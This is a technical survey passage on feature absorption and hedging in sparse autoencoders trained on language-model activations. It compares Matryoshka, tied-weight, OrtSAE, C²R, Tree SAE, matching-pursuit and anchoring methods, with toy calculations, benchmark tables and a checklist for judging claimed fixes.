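To measure hedging in language model SAEs, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, then continued training two copies, one with 64 new latents and one without. If the old latents had been hedging, adding the new latents should remove the new latents' directions from the old latents' decoders. The researchers measured how much the old decoders differed between the two copies along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions. They used decoders because absorption changes the general latent's encoder but not its decoder.

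In one smaller case, a single added latent came to represent stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets.

On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, though it was still present at 65,536. The shortest Matryoshka prefixes are in that smaller range. However, these measurements come from ordinary SAEs, and a Matryoshka prefix also gets corrections from the longer prefixes that contain it, so hedging in a trained Matryoshka SAE could be weaker.

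### Balancing the prefix losses

Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it. Chanin and colleagues therefore proposed multiplying each prefix's loss by a coefficient $\beta_m$, chosen so that the two effects cancel. Setting every coefficient to 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE, and setting all but the full dictionary's to 0 gives an ordinary SAE.

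One experiment used a parent feature with three equally common children and a small prefix of one latent. The SAE started at the correct solution to test whether training would move it away. Setting the coefficient on the small prefix's loss to 0 led to absorption. Training the prefix without any influence from the full dictionary, equivalent to an infinite coefficient, led to hedging. With a coefficient of 0.25, the SAE stayed almost perfect.

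The cancellation breaks down when children differ in frequency. With children that accompany the parent 2%, 20% and 50% of the time, the best single coefficient, about 0.17, left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common. As the two calculations above show, this happens because the pull toward hedging grows with the child's frequency, while the pull toward absorption doesn't depend on it. A separate coefficient for each latent might do better, but the researchers left that for future work.

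For Gemma-2-2B, they used prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, made each coefficient a fixed multiple of the next one, and trained ten SAEs for each multiple. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives coefficients of 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, did better than either extreme on sparse probing, letter splitting and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), and absorption stayed low. SCR scores were better at higher multiples, which the researchers couldn't explain. Chanin's later audit found problems with both TPP and SCR, so the gain in sparse probing is the best evidence.

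Short prefixes can also get too little weight. Bussmann and colleagues tried weighting each prefix by the number of latents it adds, which in their five-prefix design would give the shortest prefix only 6% of the full dictionary's weight. Predictions then suffered no more than with BatchTopK, but absorption was worse than with equal weights. In another variant, they stopped the longer prefixes' errors from influencing the shorter ones, much like the infinite coefficient in the toy model. This reduced absorption at low L0 but worsened sparse probing and SCR, as one would expect if hedging had replaced absorption.

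### Reusing a distilled core

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find general latents that stay useful across training runs and build new dictionaries around them. They started from a released Matryoshka SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents, and repeated a cycle:

1. Score each latent in the shortest prefix by its effect on the model's next-token loss. The score multiplies the latent's activation by the slope of the loss along its decoder direction.
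2. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. This set is the core.
3. Start a new SAE that includes the core in every prefix. Copy only the core's encoder directions and freeze them. Everything else, including the whole decoder, starts from scratch.
4. Train the new SAE and return to step 1.

After seven cycles, Martin-Linares and Ling took the 197 latents that had been in the core in both of the last two rounds and trained new SAEs around them at six sparsity levels. Their charts show lower absorption than in ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, but the text gives no numbers. At the lowest L0 values, the scores for written descriptions dropped sharply.

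The core latents in the main version don't count toward the sparsity limit, so these SAEs have more active latents than their nominal targets. The extra active latents could lower absorption by themselves. A second version applied the usual limit to every latent and showed similar overall trends, so the extra latents are less likely to explain the whole improvement.

The frozen encoder offers a better explanation. Absorption requires the general latent's encoder to subtract the child's direction, and a frozen direction can't learn to do that. It also keeps any subtraction it had already learned, so the original latents may still fail to fire on some inputs where they should. Martin-Linares and Ling didn't test this, and they don't say whether the 197 latents include any for first letters, so it's hard to tell whether the core itself improved the absorption score.

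To check the selection, they trained an SAE with a core of random directions. Use of the random core fell toward zero during training, while the distilled core stayed active. Finding the distilled core takes several full training runs, but each SAE built on it needs no more compute than an ordinary Matryoshka SAE.

### Adoption in public releases

Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's collection for the Gemma 3 models, uses nested training. It covers every layer of five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and its widest SAEs have about a million latents. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* attributes the choice of nested training to earlier work documenting that a Matryoshka loss helps reduce absorption. In a blog post, Google DeepMind (2025) also said that the technique resolves certain flaws found in the first Gemma Scope.

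*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports reconstruction, firing frequencies and scores for written descriptions, but no absorption score, so it has no measurement to support the claim that nested training reduces absorption. It lists whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open question. An appendix shows that early latents fire more often than late ones, which confirms that the nested loss had some effect on their order. The paper doesn't give the prefix lengths, so a user can't tell which pairs of latents a boundary separates.

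McDougall and colleagues also added a penalty on latents that fire very often, which may work against general latents. With a strong version of the penalty, no latent fired on more than 10% of tokens. A "starts with S" latent is well below that limit. But a concept such as "noun" is present on more than 10% of tokens in ordinary text, so no single latent could fire on every instance of it, even with nested prefixes.

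A smaller release, *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, takes the opposite view of frequent latents. Its SAEs were trained on 750 million tokens and start with a prefix of only 128 latents. The post argues that they should contain more meaningful high-frequency latents than ordinary SAEs because absorption should break up fewer of them. One example latent, from an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, fires very noisily on prepositions and similar words. The post warns that hedging may have distorted such latents instead.

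## Other changes to training and encoding that reduce absorption

A nested loss raises the loss of absorbed solutions, but the SAE can still learn one, in which the general latent's encoder subtracts the child feature and the child latent's decoder adds the parent feature. Several other methods try to prevent one of these two changes directly by constraining the weights, penalising overlap between latents, fixing which latents can fire together, or replacing the encoder.

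### Tying the encoder to the decoder

In an SAE with tied weights, each latent uses the same direction to determine when it fires and to write its output. Tying the weights eliminated absorption in the toy experiments with four and ten features.

A tied SAE can still learn a general latent that does not fire when the child is present, but this raises the L1 penalty on inputs with the parent alone. Suppose its two latents have the directions $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. On an input with both features, only the sum latent fires, and the reconstruction is perfect. On an input with the parent alone, both latents have to fire, each at 0.71. With the parent on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, the average L1 penalty is $\sqrt{2} \times 0.25 \approx 0.354$, compared with 0.300 for the clean solution.

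This calculation, which leaves out bias terms and isn't in the published work, suggests that the absorbed arrangement has the lower penalty if the child is present in more than about 41% of the parent's occurrences. Tying should therefore work better for a concept with many rare children, such as a first letter, than for one with a single very common child. In the toy experiments, the child accompanied the parent only 20% of the time.

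Tying the encoder and decoder weights worsens reconstruction when features overlap. With ten features in nine dimensions, the tied SAE still found every feature, but its reconstruction error was no longer zero. Tying prevents the encoder from subtracting interference from overlapping features without also changing the latent's decoder direction.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had already used tied weights in SAEs for the language model Pythia-70M, partly on the grounds that the directions that detect and define a feature should be the same or very similar. In many later SAEs, the two directions differ substantially. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average encoder–decoder cosine similarity of about 0.8 in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and much lower values in a similar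 collection for Llama-3.1-8B.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) compared tied and untied SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Tying led to fewer dead latents but worse reconstruction. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also trained tied SAEs, on Pythia-70M, and evaluated reconstruction, next-token prediction and dead latents. Neither study measured absorption, and nobody appears to have published an absorption score for a tied SAE on a language model. Getting one would take little compute, since Brzozowski and Chung trained each SAE in about 13 minutes on one data-centre graphics card, and SAEBench's absorption test takes about an hour including preparation.

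### Why looser constraints don't help

Brzozowski and Chung's own method is a looser version of tying. It requires each latent's encoder and decoder directions to have an inner product of exactly 1 but otherwise lets them differ. They report better reconstruction, almost no dead latents and more similar dictionaries across random seeds. There is little reason to expect less absorption, however, because the absorbed solution already meets the constraint. For any degree of absorption $\delta$,

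$$(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot f_1 = 1, \qquad f_2\cdot(f_2 + \delta f_1) = 1.$$

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises the inner product between one latent's encoder and a different latent's decoder, to discourage duplicates such as several latents for "dog". Absorption gets past this penalty too:

$$(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_2 + \delta f_1) = \delta - \delta = 0.$$

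The encoder and decoder match as well in the absorbed solution as in the clean one, so comparing encoders with decoders can't distinguish the two solutions unless the constraint is as strict as tying. Comparing the two decoders with each other does distinguish the solutions, because the decoders' inner product is $\delta$.

### Penalising overlap between decoders

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalizes high cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction and the most similar other decoder direction. In the two-feature model with unit-length columns, the cosine between the parent's and child's decoder directions is $\delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which is 0 for the clean solution and 0.71 for full absorption.

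If the penalty for this pair is $\gamma$ times the squared cosine, it grows with $\delta^2$, while the L1 saving grows with $\delta$. For small values, the best compromise is

$$\delta \approx \frac{\lambda\,p_{11}}{2\gamma}.$$

Some partial absorption therefore remains, and it should be worse for common children than for rare ones.

Comparing every pair of latents would be slow in a wide dictionary, so the method shuffles the latents into random groups and compares only pairs within each group. With 65,536 latents in groups of 8,192, each check covers an eighth of the pairs. Running this check every fifth training step keeps the extra training time below 10%. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses a related penalty on the squared inner products of all pairs of decoder directions, aiming to change one feature without disturbing others.

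Concepts can also overlap for legitimate reasons. For example, a model may well represent Monday and Tuesday with similar directions because the two are similar. In tests by Jin and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B, the average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.33 in a BatchTopK SAE and 0.10 in an OrtSAE, compared with about 0.09 for the same number of random directions. A dictionary of real concepts with almost no similar neighbours has probably lost some real similarities as well as false ones. OrtSAE also had more dead latents than BatchTopK (4.6% vs. 0.06%).

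### Consistency across a batch

C²R, Jin and colleagues' method, adds a penalty that depends on latents' activations as well as their directions. Let $z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s activations across a training batch, $j(i)$ the latent with the most similar decoder direction, and $\rho_i$ the cosine between the two, with negative values set to zero. For $h$ latents, the added term is

$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h} \rho_i^2\,\bigl(\|z_i\|_2 + \|z_{j(i)}\|_2\bigr).$$

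The reasoning starts from the lengths in the brackets. An L1 penalty adds up activations one input at a time, so it always rewards moving the parent's direction into the child's latent. Measuring each latent's length over a whole batch can reverse this. Take a batch of 100 inputs, 20 with the parent alone and 5 with both features:

| | Sum of the two lengths | Squared cosine | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
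| Clean solution, $\delta = 0$ | $\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} \approx 7.24$ | 0 | 0 |
| Partial absorption, $\delta = 1/3$ | 7.07 | 0.1 | 0.71 |
| Full absorption, $\delta = 1$ | $\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} \approx 7.63$ | 0.5 | 3.82 |

The sum is largest for full absorption, smaller for the clean solution, and smallest for partial absorption, so the lengths alone would push the SAE towards partial absorption. The squared cosine corrects this and, in this example, accounts for nearly all of the difference in the penalty. C²R then acts much like OrtSAE, but puts more pressure on latents that fire often or strongly.

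Jin and colleagues prove that the sum of lengths discourages absorption when $\delta$ is above a threshold, which is 1/3 in this example. In their trained SAEs, 88.1% of absorption pairs had a $\delta$ above the threshold for that pair. The threshold is about 0.10 for a pair with the median ratio of parent to child activity.

These are the absorption scores for C²R and other methods, all with 65,536 latents and a target L0 of 100. Lower scores are better. The first column shows averages over five seeds with 95% confidence intervals, and the other columns show single runs.

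| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | Qwen3-8B, layer 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.109 | 0.147 | 0.007 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.098 | 0.003 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.041 | 0.002 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

Both overlap penalties clearly reduce the score on Gemma-2-2B. The evidence that C²R beats OrtSAE is weaker because their confidence intervals overlap at layer 12. But C²R also scored lower in the three single-run columns and in two further tests with more or different training text, so it probably has a small advantage. The Qwen scores are too close to zero to rank the methods.

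Jin and colleagues describe C²R as having the least absorption among methods that keep high reconstruction. That description excludes Matryoshka SAEs because of a small difference in reconstruction, even though they had less absorption than C²R everywhere except on Qwen. On a scale where 1 means the reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged, the Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.9597 at layer 12 and C²R scored 0.9628. At layer 20 of the same model, their scores were equal. C²R is a reasonable choice for avoiding the hedging that short prefixes cause, but these results don't show that it reduces absorption more than nesting does.

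The method's main setting is the penalty weight. Doubling it from the recommended value of 5 lowered absorption from 0.059 to 0.043 in single runs, but prediction quality fell from 0.963 to 0.952. Removing the cosine factor, so that the penalty also applied to unrelated latents, cut prediction quality to 0.844. C²R also works with other SAEs. Adding it to plain TopK lowered absorption from 0.268 to 0.075 with no loss of prediction quality. Training takes slightly longer than with OrtSAE. About 0.9% of latents were dead.

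### Building a tree into the dictionary

*Tree SAE* arranges latents in two or four levels. It assigns each specific latent a more general parent, and the specific latent can fire only when its parent fires. If the parent of the "short" latent is the general latent for "starts with S", and that parent fails to fire on "short", then the "short" latent can't fire either, and the reconstruction loses everything specific to the word. The "short" latent therefore can't fully absorb its parent.

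Partial absorption is still possible, because a child latent can fire as long as its parent's activation is above zero. Each latent also has only one parent, but a word can belong to several categories. For example, "short" starts with S, is an adjective and describes length. If the tree places the latent for "short" under a latent for sizes, the "short" latent can still fire when the "starts with S" latent doesn't.

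The training loss partly closes this gap. It is nested like a Matryoshka SAE's, so when a top-level latent fails to fire on an input that contains its concept, reconstruction error increases whichever parent is selected in the tree.

Two latents can meet the condition that the parent fires whenever the child does, even if their concepts are unrelated. In a trained Tree SAE, one latent fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", but also fires weakly on all the political words that activate another latent, such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The paper therefore adds a reconstruction condition, which requires both latents' decoder directions to align with a probe for the child's concept. As a child of the time latent, the political latent fails this test, while latents for specific times pass. Tree SAEs produced many more pairs that met both conditions than the other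 designs did.

The researchers trained SAEs with about 24,600 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, at L0 values from 32 to 80, and matched the sparsity of each level to a Matryoshka SAE. Their charts show similar absorption for Tree and Matryoshka SAEs, and much less than for TopK. With about 6,000 latents, Tree SAEs absorbed less than Matryoshka SAEs. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. Since Tree and Matryoshka SAEs use a similar loss and had similar absorption at the main width, the loss probably accounts for most of the reduction in absorption there, and the fixed tree is mainly useful for finding related latents.

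These results conflict with Dalili and Mahdavi's, in which Matryoshka SAEs had the most absorption on first letters in GPT-2 small, possibly because the Tree SAE study counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 score is above 0.4. This rule excludes letters that a dictionary doesn't represent, and counting those letters can inflate an absorption score. The two studies also used different layers and training settings.

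The main drawback of the tree is dead latents. A child assigned to a parent that rarely fires gets almost no training. To reduce this, the training procedure regularly moves dead children to parents with high accumulated reconstruction loss. In one run with four levels, this lowered the share of dead latents in one level from 8% to almost zero, but the paper still lists dead latents as a limitation.

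*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics*, which uses the encoder–decoder penalty, also puts general latents at a top level and specific ones below. Its loss includes a separate reconstruction term for the top level, with a weight of 0.1. That term could discourage absorption in the same way as a short Matryoshka prefix, though the encoder–decoder penalty can't. Subspace-aware SAEs sort latents into groups and remove the incentive for absorption only within a group.

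### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder computes all the latents at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that works in steps:

1. Start with the whole activation vector as the unexplained remainder.
2. Find the latent whose decoder direction has the largest inner product with the remainder.
3. Add that latent's contribution to the reconstruction and subtract it from the remainder.
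4. Repeat for a set number of steps.

After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just used. The researchers expected this to suit hierarchies in which parent and child directions are perpendicular, because the encoder could account for the parent first and then search the remainder for the child.

On synthetic data with 20 features (11 parents, three of which had three children each), ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents' directions. A Matryoshka SAE avoided absorption but gave sibling latents negative overlap. Only matching pursuit recovered both the hierarchy and the similarity between siblings, as long as the siblings weren't too similar.

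In the *Tree SAE* study's comparison on GPT-2, however, matching pursuit SAEs had more absorption than TopK SAEs, even though they had the best reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs also scored poorly as detectors on SynthSAEBench.

The two-feature model suggests why. Suppose the dictionary contains the absorbed directions $f_1$ and $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. On an input with both features, their inner products with the input are 1 and 1.41, so the encoder picks the combined latent first. This leaves no residual, so the general latent does not fire, even though no encoder has learned to subtract the child. A clean dictionary would need two steps for this input, so a tight limit on steps favors absorption just as a small $k$ does in a TopK SAE. The synthetic test may have succeeded because it allowed enough steps for every feature present.

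Another result from Costa and colleagues fits this account. On vision models, the directions in matching pursuit dictionaries overlapped more than those in other SAEs, but the directions of latents that fired on the same input overlapped less. Absorption would produce this pattern, because the general latent and the absorbing latent point in similar directions but rarely fire together. Ordinary splitting would also produce it, so it isn't proof of absorption.

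Users can add steps to matching pursuit after training, and each one improves the reconstruction or leaves it unchanged. But the encoder has to search the dictionary again at every step, so it needs much more computation than an ordinary encoder. Costa and colleagues say they designed the method to study hierarchical structure, not as a generally better SAE.

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) changes the encoder so that each latent can fire only when two underlying units are both active, and many latents share these units. On Gemma-2-2B, at L0 values from 8 to 64, this design tended to score lower than TopK on both the mean absorption fraction and full absorption, with about as much splitting. The paper hypothesizes that requiring two active units limits full absorption.

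### Anchoring latents to known directions

If researchers already know the direction of a concept, they can hold a latent near it during training. Tang and colleagues call this feature anchoring. They choose $k$ known directions, reserve the first $k$ latents for them, and add

$$\lambda_{\text{anchor}}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\|e_i - u_i\|_2^2 + \|d_i - u_i\|_2^2\right)$$

to the loss, where $e_i$ and $d_i$ are latent $i$'s encoder and decoder directions and $u_i$ is the known direction.

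Anchoring is a soft form of tying for the chosen latents. In the two-feature model, an anchored general latent that subtracts $\delta f_2$ in its encoder incurs a penalty of $\lambda_{\text{anchor}}\delta^2$. If the decoder lengths are free, the best value is $\delta = \lambda p_{11}/(2\lambda_{\text{anchor}})$. With an L1 coefficient of 0.05, a child feature active on 5% of inputs and an anchoring weight of 1, $\delta$ is about 0.001, so absorption almost disappears.

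Tang and colleagues measured feature recovery and did not test this prediction about absorption. On synthetic data with 1,000 features, anchoring some of them raised BatchTopK SAEs' recovery of the others from 84.8% to 89.4%. The gains for TopK and Matryoshka SAEs were similar. The data had no parent–child pairs with separate directions, so the result doesn't show whether anchoring prevents a hole.

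The test on real data used embeddings of ImageNet photographs from the vision model CLIP, with the average embedding of each class as its direction. With 30 anchors, the share of classes that TopK SAEs matched closely rose from zero to 24%. An average embedding also contains whatever most photographs have in common, so one anchored latent may match several similar classes, which could account for part of the gain.

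Anchoring also requires labels for the general concept. Someone who has those labels can train a linear probe, which is usually a better detector. Anchoring makes more sense for studying how a known concept interacts with the rest of the dictionary.

### Comparing the methods

Only rows with the same letter in the last column of this table are directly comparable. The reconstruction scores in group A measure how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions, where 1 is best.

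| Method | Model | L0 | Absorption measure | Absorption | Reconstruction | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 100 | First letters, SAEBench code, version unclear | 0.191 | 0.9621 | A |
| OrtSAE | Same | 100 | Same | 0.082 | 0.9615 | A |
| C²R | Same | 100 | Same | 0.066 | 0.9628 | A |
| Matryoshka | Same | 100 | Same | 0.036 | 0.9597 | A |
| Tree SAE | GPT-2 small, layer 5 | 32–80 | First letters, charts only | Below TopK, close to Matryoshka | Better than TopK and Matryoshka | B |
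| Matching pursuit | Same | Varies by input | Same | Above TopK | Best of the four designs | B |
| Tied weights | Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B | Several | None | Not measured | Worse than untied | None |
| Feature anchoring | Synthetic data and CLIP | Not stated | None | Not measured | Feature recovery only | None |

In group A, "version unclear" means that Jin and colleagues give one absorption score without saying whether it is SAEBench's fraction or its full-absorption rate. They describe it in terms of how often the general latent fails to fire, which sounds more like the full rate.

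Scores for the same kind of SAE can differ greatly between papers. Jin and colleagues reported a score of 0.007 for BatchTopK on Qwen3-8B, while Ghosh and colleagues reported about 0.12 at a similar L0. Differences in layer, training data and score version could all contribute to the gap.

### How to judge a claimed fix

A paper that claims to reduce absorption should make the following checks possible:

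1. **Match width and measured L0.** The new method and its baseline need the same number of latents and nearly the same average number active on the test text, at several levels of sparsity.
2. **Train several seeds of each.** The confidence intervals above imply a standard deviation between runs of about 0.02 for BatchTopK and 0.005 for Matryoshka. Two or three runs each are enough to tell OrtSAE from BatchTopK. Reliably separating OrtSAE from C²R would take roughly 15 runs of each.
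3. **Report full and partial absorption.** A rule like Tree SAE's can prevent a parent latent from switching off while still letting it fire very weakly, and a full-absorption rate would miss the difference.
4. **Test a hierarchy that played no part in tuning.** Nearly all the results in this section come from first letters. Weekdays, countries or other labelled concept families would show whether the gain carries over. The researchers should fix the method's settings before looking at these scores.
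5. **Check the general latent's recall and precision.** If absorption has really fallen, the general latent should fire on more of the words it used to miss, without firing on many wrong ones.

The recall check matters most for OrtSAE and C²R, because their penalties act directly on the decoder overlap that projection-based scores use. Suppose the "short" latent's cosine with the "starts with S" probe falls from 0.12 to 0.09. It is now below the 0.1 minimum that Dalili and Mahdavi used for the fractional score, so measured absorption drops. But the general latent may still not activate on "short", with the missing direction now spread over several latents or lost in the reconstruction error. Jin and colleagues don't report recall for the letter latents, so their results don't rule this out.

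Letters without a usable main latent also need separate treatment. The *Tree SAE* F1 cut-off of 0.4 is a sensible way to exclude them, provided the paper reports how many letters each method loses. Otherwise, a dictionary with good latents for only a few letters could appear to have less absorption than one that represents the whole alphabet.
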